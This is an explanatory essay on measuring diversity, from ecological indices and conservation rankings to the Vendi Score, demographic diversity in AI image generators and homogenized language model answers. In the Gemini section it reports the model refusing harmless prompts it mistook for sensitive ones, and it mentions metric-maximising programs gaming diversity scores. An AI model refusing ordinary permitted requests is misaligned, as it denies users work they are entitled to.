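Hill numbers treat any two species as completely different. As Leinster and Cobbold point out, this makes six species of barnacle as diverse as six dramatically different animals. Their own formula also takes a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of species. From these it calculates how ordinary each species is, meaning how similar one of its members is, on average, to an animal picked at random from the community:

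ordinariness of a species = sum of (its similarity to each species × that species' share)

*D* = (sum of *p* × ordinariness^(*q*−1))^(1/(1−*q*))

When *q* is 2, *D* is 1 divided by the average similarity of two animals chosen at random. If different species have nothing in common, ordinariness equals *p* and the formula gives the Hill numbers again.

Suppose the three species in pond B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while the ten in pond A are completely dissimilar. Each species in B then has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or 0.933, so B's diversity falls from 3 to 1/0.933, or 1.07. A's diversity is still 1.21 when *q* is 2, and A is now more diverse than B at every value of *q*. But if A's ten species also have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, B is more diverse at every value, even when *q* is 0 and rare species count most.

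Leinster and Cobbold show a similar reversal with six species of butterfly in the Ecuadorian rainforest. The counts come from traps in the canopy and in the understorey below it. Nobody had measured how similar the species were, so Leinster and Cobbold gave two species a similarity of 0.5 if they belonged to the same genus and 0 otherwise. With *q* at 2, their counts give these results:

| Similarity within a genus | Canopy | Understorey |
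|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.84 |

Almost three quarters of the canopy butterflies belonged to one genus, *Memphis*, compared with about two fifths of those in the understorey. Leinster and Cobbold admit that the similarity of 0.5 was arbitrary. But for this value of *q*, any similarity above about 0.2 would make the understorey more diverse, so the reversal doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.5.

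An ecologist who doesn't choose a similarity has in effect chosen 0, which usually makes a community look more diverse than it is. Even researchers who use the formula can forget this. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the places AI image generators depict, but describes the Hill number as always the smaller of the two measures, which is the wrong way round.

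Including similarity also makes the measure less sensitive to how biologists classify species. Suppose they decide that a species with 60% of the animals is really two species with 30% each. If the other species have shares of 10% and 30%, the Hill number for an infinite *q* jumps from 1.67 to 3.33, though the animals are the same. With a similarity of 0.9 between the two new species, it rises only to 1.75.

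Leinster and Cobbold defend the measure against the possible objection that choosing similarities makes it subjective. They argue that "diversity *is* subjective", because it depends on which characteristics a person thinks are important. One community can be more diverse than another genetically but less diverse in what its species do.

### Noah's budget

Conservationists usually can't save everything, so they need to know how much each species adds. The economist Martin Weitzman compared them to Noah with an ark that is too small. According to Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, the result is a ranking practical enough to suggest what to look at when setting priorities. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains its ingredients, which combine as follows:

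priority = (distinctiveness + utility) × gain in survival probability / cost

Distinctiveness depends on how far a species is from its relatives. Utility covers every other reason to want the species, such as the charm of pandas and the usefulness of goats. Noah boards species in order of priority until the money runs out.

The value judgement lies mainly in the first bracket. Suppose a lizard has a distinctiveness of 8 and no utility, while a panda has a distinctiveness of 3. If saving either would cost the same and work equally well, the panda takes priority once someone assigns it a utility above 5. DNA measurements can't determine that utility. Governments already make such judgements without writing them down. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) reports that large, furry or feathered animals seem to attract most of the official attention and funding, which puts the sand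 skink, a small Florida lizard, at a disadvantage.

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, had already tried out his ideas on the world's fifteen species of crane. He left out utility to concentrate on diversity, and measured the distance between two species by how much their DNA differs. His formula builds up the diversity of a set one species at a time:

*V*(set) = the largest value, over all species *i* in the set, of *V*(set without *i*) + distance from *i* to its nearest relative in the rest

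If the distances fit neatly on a family tree, this measure equals the total length of the tree's branches. The whooping crane is on a short branch because the Eurasian crane is a close relative. The two crowned cranes are close to each other but very far from the other thirteen species.

Weitzman combined these distances with experts' estimates of each species' chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years. He then calculated two measures of priority. Marginal diversity is the expected gain from cutting a species' risk by one percentage point. Elasticity is the expected gain from cutting the risk by a given proportion, such as a tenth.

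| Crane | Risk of extinction | Rank by risk | Rank by marginal diversity | Rank by elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian | 35% | joint 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| Whooping | 35% | joint 1st | 12th | 5th |
| Red-crowned | 29% | 3rd | 13th | 8th |
| White-naped | 21% | 5th | 4th | 2nd |
| Grey crowned | 6% | 10th | 1st | 7th |
| Sandhill | 1% | 15th | 2nd | 14th |

The sandhill crane, the safest of all, ranks second by one measure and second to last by the other. The right measure depends on costs. If each percentage point of safety costs the same for every species, Noah should use marginal diversity. If reducing a high risk is cheaper than reducing a low one, elasticity may be better. Weitzman thought elasticity was the more useful guide when nobody knows the costs.

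Marginal diversity surprisingly favours protecting the safer of two crowned crane species at the expense of the endangered one. The black crowned crane has a 19% risk of extinction and the grey crowned crane has a 6% risk. Raising the first risk to 20% and lowering the second to 5% reduces the chance of losing both species from 1.14% to 1.00%. Weitzman's measure favours this change because either species alone would preserve most of what is distinctive about the pair. He thought this counted against the American habit of waiting until a species is nearly extinct and then spending heavily on it.

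The result depends on rough data and on an assumption about costs. Weitzman describes the extinction risks as best guesses. His source had few measurements for the black crowned crane, so he filled most of the gaps with averages that made the two crowned cranes almost equally distant from the rest. He also found that the paradox disappears if costs are proportional to risk. Even with imprecise figures, though, the table shows that two reasonable measures can produce very different lists from the same birds and the same distances.

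Conservationists do use rankings of this kind. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) reports that Weitzman's approach has changed how New Zealand allocates some of its conservation funding. It also shows that his ranking can reverse when species depend on each other. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, for instance, protecting the prey helps both. Since 2007, a scheme called EDGE has ranked threatened species by their evolutionary distinctiveness and risk of extinction. Its revised method, which *The EDGE2 protocol* applies to the world's mammals, also accounts for the extinction risk of close relatives, as Weitzman did with the cranes.

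### A whale, a rhino and a shark

Weitzman starts from distances, but a distance between two species already summarises many differences. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from the features themselves. Each feature has a weight, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of all the features that at least one member has:

diversity of a set = sum of the weights of the features found in it

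A feature counts only once, so a second mammal adds nothing for being a mammal.

Suppose a whale is already on the ark and there is room for either a rhino or a shark. The rhino would add a land animal and the shark a fish. Suppose also that each species has unique features worth 5 in total, and that two people disagree about the other weights.

| | Mammal or fish: weight of each | Land or sea: weight of each | Whale and rhino | Whale and shark |
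|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| Second person | 1 | 3 | 17 | 15 |

They agree on every fact about the three animals and still choose differently. This is the same problem as with the two shelves of books, except that here the relative weights of the features are explicit.

The theory's openness means it can require a huge number of weights, because any group of species might share a feature that no other species has. Fifteen crane species can form 32,767 such groups but only 105 pairs, so it would be much easier to measure the distance between each pair, as Weitzman did. Nehring and Puppe show that the simplest version of his rule works exactly when the features nest inside one another, as "mammal" nests inside "vertebrate". "Ocean-living" breaks this pattern, since it includes whales and sharks but not rhinos. Distances are still enough in some other cases, but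 not all.

Here is a version of their counterexample with books. Three are already on the shelf, and there is room for either X or Y.

| | Crime? | Illustrated? | Translated? | Long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First book | no | no | no | no |
| Second book | no | no | yes | yes |
| Third book | yes | no | yes | no |
| X | no | yes | yes | no |
| Y | yes | no | no | yes |

With either choice, every pair of books on the shelf differs in exactly two features. The two shelves are therefore equally diverse under any measure based only on how many features each pair shares. But only X adds an illustrated book, so X seems the better choice if all four features matter equally.

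### The Vendi Score

Machine-learning researchers also want to measure diversity, for example to check whether a program that designs molecules keeps producing the same few. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the ecologists' approach to collections that have no species. The user supplies a function that gives the similarity of any two items. The score puts these similarities in a square table, divides them by the number of items, and calculates the table's eigenvalues. These numbers add up to 1 and describe how the collection's variety is divided among independent directions. The score then treats them as if they were the shares of species:

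Vendi Score = *e* raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues

Five identical items score 1, and five that have nothing in common score 5.

The score can rank the two shelves of books once someone decides how much authors and genres count. With equal weights, each shelf scores 3.41. If sharing an author counts for 0.7 and sharing a genre for 0.3, the shelf with five authors scores 4.32 and the one with five genres scores 2.42. With the weights reversed, the two shelves trade scores. Friedman and Dieng present the choice of weights as a strength because it lets users specify the form of diversity they want.

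The Vendi Score also detects problems that a simpler measure misses. Researchers who design molecules usually average the dissimilarity of all pairs, but this average barely changes once there are many types. Ten equally common, completely different types give an average of 0.9, and a hundred give 0.99. On one benchmark, a model ranked among the most diverse by this average but last by the Vendi Score. The model had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

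Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly, so they recommend using the score alongside a separate measure of quality. If the similarity function is too sensitive, every collection looks diverse, and if it isn't sensitive enough, none does. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score by bringing back Hill's *q* to let users decide how much rare items count. *VendiRL* (2025) uses the score to help agents learn a varied set of skills.

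### Rules that a measure should obey

Some researchers have tried to choose among the many measures using axioms, rules that any good measure should obey. Ecologists' axioms include that *N* equally common, completely different species should score *N*, that merging two identical species should change nothing, and that diversity should fall as species become more similar. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, only the Hill numbers satisfy the ecologists' list if similarity between species is ignored. But the Hill numbers are a family of measures, and the axioms don't determine which value of *q* to use.

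The axioms become harder to satisfy when a measure accounts for how similar items are. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes three for collections of a fixed size. Increasing the distance between any two items should increase diversity, replacing a duplicate with an item that isn't a duplicate should always increase it, and tiny changes in distance should never make the score jump. None of the existing measures examined in the paper satisfies all three.

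Leinster and Cobbold's formula handles duplicates badly, since replacing a distinct item with a copy of another can raise the score. Suppose a shelf holds a crime novel, a cookbook, and a crime novel about a chef, which has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other two. With *q* set to 2, the shelf scores 1.55. Replacing the novel about the chef with a second copy of the cookbook raises the score to 1.80, because the novel resembled both of the other books and the copy resembles only one.

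The Vendi Score gets this case right, but it breaks the first rule. If two books have nothing in common and a third has a similarity of 0.6 to each, the score is 2.26. If the similarity between the first two then rises to 0.2, the score rises to 2.31. A defender could say that the first two books now account for less of the third, so the third contributes more of its own. On this view the rule is too strict, because it applies to one pair at a time and the score depends on the whole collection.

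Failures like these matter more when a program tries to maximise the measure than when a scientist compares two samples. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider sixteen points in a square. Spreading the points evenly gives an average distance of 0.71 between them, but putting four on each corner gives 0.91, the highest possible average. A program rewarded for average distance would therefore learn to produce copies of the four extreme points.

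Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all their axioms, but both take too long to compute for practical use. Satisfying a list of axioms also may not be enough. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) proposes four axioms and constructs measures that satisfy them, then shows that such measures can still give counterintuitive results, so it adds a fifth axiom.

### Short formulas and long inputs

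A sceptic about the complexity of value could argue that diversity may not be very complex, since it can be defined so briefly. Every formula here fits on one line, and even a whole family of indices needs only one extra number, *q*.

The formulas are short, but they need data. Weitzman's 105 distances between crane species came mostly from more than 1,100 laboratory comparisons of DNA. This need for data is only a partial answer to the sceptic, because the measurements describe cranes rather than anybody's values, and an AI given a short instruction such as "use genetic distance" could look them up.

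But such an instruction works only if genetic distance is what matters. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of a researcher studying how strains of the malaria parasite differ in the features that the immune system recognises. Any two strains look almost identical across the whole genome, so the researcher has to compare only the relevant part, which the formula doesn't specify. The utilities in Weitzman's ranking and the weights in Nehring and Puppe's theory pose the same problem, because someone has to supply them for every species or feature that people care about.

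In machine learning, the similarity function is often a trained network with millions of adjustable numbers. Friedman and Dieng compared such a network with a much shorter rule, which measures similarity pixel by pixel, on photographs from a hundred categories. By the shorter rule, pictures of aquarium fish were among the most diverse, because they varied in colour, brightness and orientation, and pictures of cockroaches were among the least, because many had similar white backgrounds. A program rewarded for diversity by that rule could do well by photographing the same cockroach against different backgrounds.

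## Diversity of people in generated images

When the pictures are of people, choosing which differences count becomes political. An image generator makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt, which always leaves out many details. The prompt "a builder" doesn't specify the builder's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show a person with all three. The generator fills these gaps mostly from patterns in the pictures it learned from.

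*No quick fix*, from America's Black Holocaust Museum, reports that when OpenAI previewed its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, the prompt "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" only women. OpenAI announced a remedy later that year in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender, the system would now generate people who "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

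The effect must have been large, since at most about 8% of users could have said so before. But pictures can include people of diverse backgrounds without resembling the world's population. More than a sixth of the world's people live in India, yet a set of firefighter pictures with no Indians might look diverse to most users.

By 2023 OpenAI had stopped claiming to match any particular population. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before sending it to the image generator. People in the early test pictures tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people when a prompt was vague. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) calls this a conscious choice and acknowledges that the result may not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". The rewriting also sometimes mistakenly added people to scenes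 or gave human features to things that weren't human.

### The Gemini pictures

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate images of people. When users asked for German soldiers from 1943, Gemini produced racially varied images. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over its apparent refusal to draw white people. Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* reports that some users accused the tool of anti-white bias. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public (2024)).

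The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, blamed two faults. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts that it mistook for sensitive ones.

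Raghavan also said that Gemini users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want a range of people, but that those who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

This rule is sensible but hard to apply by looking for certain words. "A Viking" mentions no race, gender or date. Even "a 1943 German soldier" specifies neither race nor gender, so the rule OpenAI announced in 2022 would, as described, have treated it like "a firefighter". A system needs some information about the German army to detect that a varied set is wrong here.

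### A doctor, a pope and a soldier

The instruction "show a range of people" leaves at least four questions open, and the answers differ from prompt to prompt.

| Question | "A doctor" | "A pope" | "A 1943 German soldier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt specify a group, place or time? | Only a profession | An office that only men have held | A country, a year and an army |
| Does the picture report fact, show the present or imagine something? | Usually shows the present | Could do any of these | Usually reports fact |
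| Which population is the baseline? | A country's doctors, the world's doctors, everyone, or an even split | Past popes, today's cardinals, or whoever the user imagines | The German army of 1943 |
| Which traits should vary? | Sex, skin colour, age among adults | Age and face, perhaps origin | Age, rank and build, but hardly ever skin colour |

The baseline is hardest to choose for pictures of doctors. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system in which the user picks a baseline and a language model looks up the figures. In the paper's worked example, doctors are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a set of twenty pictures would have eleven White doctors, four Asian, one Black and four others. An even split would have five of each. If the baseline is everyone in the world, about twelve of the twenty would come from Asia. None of these is right for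 every purpose. An American hospital might want its brochure to resemble its staff, while a Kenyan textbook should probably show mostly Kenyan doctors.

Nizam and Davis use population figures for occupations where they can find them, but not for "a person suspected of a crime". Arrest records exist, but they partly reflect how the police behave, so the system aims for an even split across six skin types instead. This seems right, though the figures for doctors also partly reflect who could get into medical school. The cases probably differ because pictures that repeat arrest statistics could make viewers more suspicious of innocent people.

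How much images of a pope should vary depends on whether they are meant to be factual or imaginative. All 267 popes have been men, and more than 200 were Italian, so an encyclopedia entry about a typical pope has little room for variety. But a novelist might want a future pope from Ghana, and an illustrator working on the medieval legend of Pope Joan needs a woman. Similarly, the musical *Hamilton* cast Black and Latino actors as America's Founding Fathers, and audiences understood that the casting wasn't a claim about the Founders' race. If a generator receives only the words "a pope", it doesn't have enough information to determine which kind of image the user wants.

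The prompt for the German soldier determines most of what he should look like, but some variety is still accurate. Four identical blond men of twenty-five would misrepresent an army that was calling up both teenagers and men in their forties. A few thousand Indian volunteers also served in German uniform, but among millions of other soldiers, so an accurate set of four pictures would almost never include one. Presenting Black soldiers as typical is a more serious error than getting a detail wrong, because it hides the racism on which the Nazi state was built.

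Diversity also depends on which set of images is considered, because a single portrait can't show a range of people. A developer could aim for variety within the few pictures that one user sees, or across the pictures that all users receive. In the second case, half the doctors could be women even though each user who asks for one picture of a doctor sees just one man or one woman.

### The cost in historical accuracy

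The Gemini pictures are anecdotal evidence, since users chose which ones to share. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem systematically with a benchmark called DoFaiR. Each of its 756 entries lists a historical event, a role in it, and the racial groups or genders of the people who filled that role. The researchers took these facts from Wikipedia with the help of a language model. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

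For each entry, a generator produced images of representative people in the role, and a face-analysis program sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. Wan and colleagues then repeated the test with instructions to be diverse. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and another stated that anyone could fill the role regardless of race or skin colour. The table gives the results on race for DALL·E 3.

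| Instruction | Racial groups correctly shown as present or absent | Groups shown beyond the historical number, per picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can fill the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions made the pictures less accurate, by a little over half a racial group per picture. But even without them, DALL·E 3 got two or three of the seven groups wrong. Some of these errors may come from the face-analysis program, which has to distinguish groups that often look alike, such as Latino and Middle Eastern people. The program worked the same way throughout, though, so it probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

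The instructions increased the number of racial groups in 55% of cases, and in about a third of those the picture became no less accurate. In those cases, the instructions may have helped by adding people whom the generator had wrongly left out.

Wan and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by having a language model think step by step before writing the prompt. This helped with race but often failed on gender. The model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event, then plan to change that because it was still following the instruction to be diverse. The best method was to search Wikipedia for the people involved, have a language model summarise who they were, and add the summary to the prompt. The pictures then became more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction.

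The test favours this remedy because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, through the same search procedure. A generator that used a different encyclopedia might score lower without being less accurate. The remedy also works only for prompts that have a historical answer, such as who signed a treaty. Wikipedia can't help decide whether "a doctor" should resemble the doctors of one country or of the world. *Synthetic History* (2025) calls balancing historical plausibility and diversity an open problem, and cites work suggesting that people accept diversity more readily when the picture gives it an authentic context.

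### Narrow defaults and overshooting

Narrow defaults were still common two years after the Gemini incident. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) requested 3,200 photorealistic pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". A face-analysis program classified 96% of the people as white. It classified none of the 1,600 people in Google's pictures as Black or Asian.

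The program may have exaggerated this, since the skin tones in Google's pictures varied more than the racial labels it assigned. Balestrio also used both models through developer services, and the companies' chatbots may add their own instructions. But neither point easily explains such a wide gap, and the differences in gender were just as striking.

| Prompt | Women in Google's pictures | Women in OpenAI's pictures |
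|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "An individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "A person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "Someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Across both companies, 61.5% of the people were women, which looks fairly balanced. But almost no user would have seen that balance, because each uses one generator at a time.

Measuring narrowness also requires a baseline. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an even split and define bias as the average distance from it. They tested seven generators, including recent models from Google and OpenAI, on scenes such as a drowning, a fire and a fall in the street. The generators were more biased by this measure in emergencies than in everyday scenes. Men made up 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders.

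An even split is an odd standard for accidents, since men drown more often than women, for example. If two thirds of real victims were men, a generator that matched reality would get a gender bias score of 16.7, worse than the 15.5 that the seven generators scored on everyday scenes. But the generators would also do badly by a realistic standard, because only 8% of the people in danger were old, although two of the six scenes were falls, which are most dangerous for older people.

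Tang and colleagues also looked at what people in the pictures did. When the prompt specified the bystander's gender, men helped in 61.5% of pictures and women in 55.6%. A set with equal numbers of men and women could therefore still show men as rescuers more often, and counting faces would not reveal this.

A simple request for variety can also overshoot in images of present-day people. Nizam and Davis tested an older generator on 30 occupations. In high-status jobs such as doctor, under 2% of the people had either of the two darkest of six skin types. They then tried EntiGen, an earlier method that adds a sentence to the prompt, similar to the second instruction in the DoFaiR test. With skin tones sorted into light, medium and dark, an even split would put a third of the people in each group. With EntiGen, 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs were dark-skinned.

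Nizam and Davis suggest that this happens because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin. A generator therefore responds strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin". Their system works out how many pictures of each kind the chosen baseline requires, then writes a separate prompt for each kind, such as "a doctor with medium skin", instead of asking for diversity in general. When the target was an even split, the two darkest skin types rose to 30% in high-status jobs, close to the intended third. The method worked on all four generators they tried, though none was a current model.

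### Who chooses the default?

The Gemini pictures became a lasting example in American politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on which language models federal agencies may buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Without naming Gemini, he wrote that one major model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was trained to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Another model, he wrote, had refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but agreed to make them for other races.

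Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. But the order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, so these rules largely don't cover the pictures Trump complained about.

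Critics of Gemini have a strong case about the historical pictures. A user who asks for a German soldier from 1943 hasn't asked Gemini to change the facts about who fought for Germany. It is also unfair to draw one race on request and refuse to draw another, which Google said it never intended. People can object to both and still want pictures of doctors to include people of different races.

The order goes further, because its description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". This suggests that a prompt such as "a doctor" has an unmanipulated mix of people to go back to, which many researchers deny. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that all AI systems contain bias from their data and design, since someone chooses where the data comes from. Balestrio calls a generator's picture of "a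 person" a normative statement about who counts as the default.

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the data. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on all of it. The DALL·E 3 system card explains that women were overrepresented in the sexual pictures that the filters removed. The filters could therefore unintentionally make women appear less often in other kinds of images.

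Supporters of the order can reply that it forbids only intentional judgements, and that there is a moral difference between a skew that a company inherits and one that it adds. This distinction is fair when the company doesn't know about the skew. It is weaker once the company has measured its default and decided to keep it, because a default of 96% white is then as much a choice as an even split.

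Openness might partly satisfy both sides. The order lets companies meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their instructions to the model, and Nizam and Davis want generators to show which baseline they use so that people can dispute it. A user who could see and change the baseline would have less reason to complain of a hidden agenda. But many people never change their settings, so the company's default would still determine most of what they saw.

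In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance on applying the order to federal contracts. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to collect documents about each language model they buy and lets them ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. For image generators, agencies must follow it only "where practicable". Hickok supports the aim of unbiased AI but objects to letting companies evaluate themselves.

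The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles", among other things (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version the agency issued that autumn mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Companies must instead make "reasonable efforts" to keep their models factual. The government may still test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

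The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and suggested that contracts define their key terms, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The executive order defines "agency" and "LLM", but not "neutral".

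## Varied answers from language models

Language models repeat similar answers, much as image generators repeat similar faces. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and eight people to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. Five of GPT-4o's answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist again, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The people answered Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

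Researchers call this narrowing towards a few typical forms homogenization. The word also covers the narrowing of what people write with a model's help.

People want varied answers for different reasons. Someone naming a filly wants a few names that are really different from each other. Someone who worries about millions of people consulting the same model wants those people to get different ideas. A model that gave every user the same ten excellent names would help each owner, but many horses would end up with the same name.

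### Why training narrows the answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can answer the same question in many ways. Developers then usually add preference training, which raises the probability of the kinds of answers people rate highly.

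Raters seem to like typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The answer to which a base model gave the higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. When several answers are equally good, this liking breaks the tie, and ideal preference training produces

new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

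Here *α* is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and *β* is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the exponent *γ* is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The raters' slight preference for the familiar joke reduces the variety of jokes the model tells, even though they never asked for that.

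Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be for better writing. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed markers chat systems put around each message also make answers less varied. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that further training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

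### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79% of the other 100.

Twenty models then answered each of 1,100 open-ended prompts ten times. The benchmark also combines variety and quality into one score, based on a hypothetical user who has an 80% chance of asking for another answer after each one. A repeated answer gets zero, and a new one gets a quality mark out of 10 from an automatic scorer. Later answers count for less because the user may never see them.

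| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Combined score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest Llama model gave the most, but its combined score was lower than GPT-4o's, so many of its answers must have been poor.

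For a hundred of the prompts, the researchers compared the models' answers with their own eight and found that most leading models gave less varied answers. Eight colleagues at one university are a small sample, but they probably differ less than eight strangers would, which makes the result more convincing.

### Five metaphors for time

Other studies use other measures, which can give conflicting results even for five short answers. Suppose a model gives the answers below to the request "Write a metaphor about time". An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a text, and researchers compare two texts by comparing their lists. The similarities and quality marks are invented for illustration.

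| Answer | Words not used before | Embedding similarity to the first answer | New meaning? | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river. | 4 | 1.00 | Yes | 7 |
| The hours flow past us like water. | 7 | 0.68 | No | 7 |
| Time is a thief. | 1 | 0.74 | Yes | 7 |
| Time is a stapler. | 1 | 0.55 | Yes | 3 |
| Purple the seventeen of quietly. | 4 | 0.10 | Matches nothing earlier | 1 |

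Counting words makes the second answer the most valuable addition, though it only rewords the first. Embedding distance favours the nonsense, and it puts "Time is a thief" closer to "Time is a river" than the rewording is, because the two sentences have the same form. The *NoveltyBench* method counts four different answers, since the nonsense matches none of the others. If an answer also needs a mark of at least 5, only the river and the thief are left.

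The five answers have a combined score of 4.0, while five different answers that each earned a 7 would have scored 7. The score also depends on how patient the imaginary user is, and on a judgment about the stapler that may be wrong. The Vendi Score wouldn't avoid the problem, because it takes a similarity measure as input.

### Do different models think alike?

The best-known evidence of homogenization comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which used embeddings to measure how similar models' answers are. The study collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, then selected 100 and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a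 motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* reports a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. They looked at answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs were above 0.8, which is two to three times as many, so some of the effect remains under the fairer comparison. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind*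 describes the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.

The two teams also disagree about the models' metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors and saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 new answers from 15 more recent models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and dozens of comparisons were rarer still, including glaciers and candles. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

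The evidence that models repeat themselves is strong, and the newer models were no better, with an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same request. How much narrower their answers are than people's is much less certain, because neither study has a human comparison, and people have also been comparing time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from paid volunteers online, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

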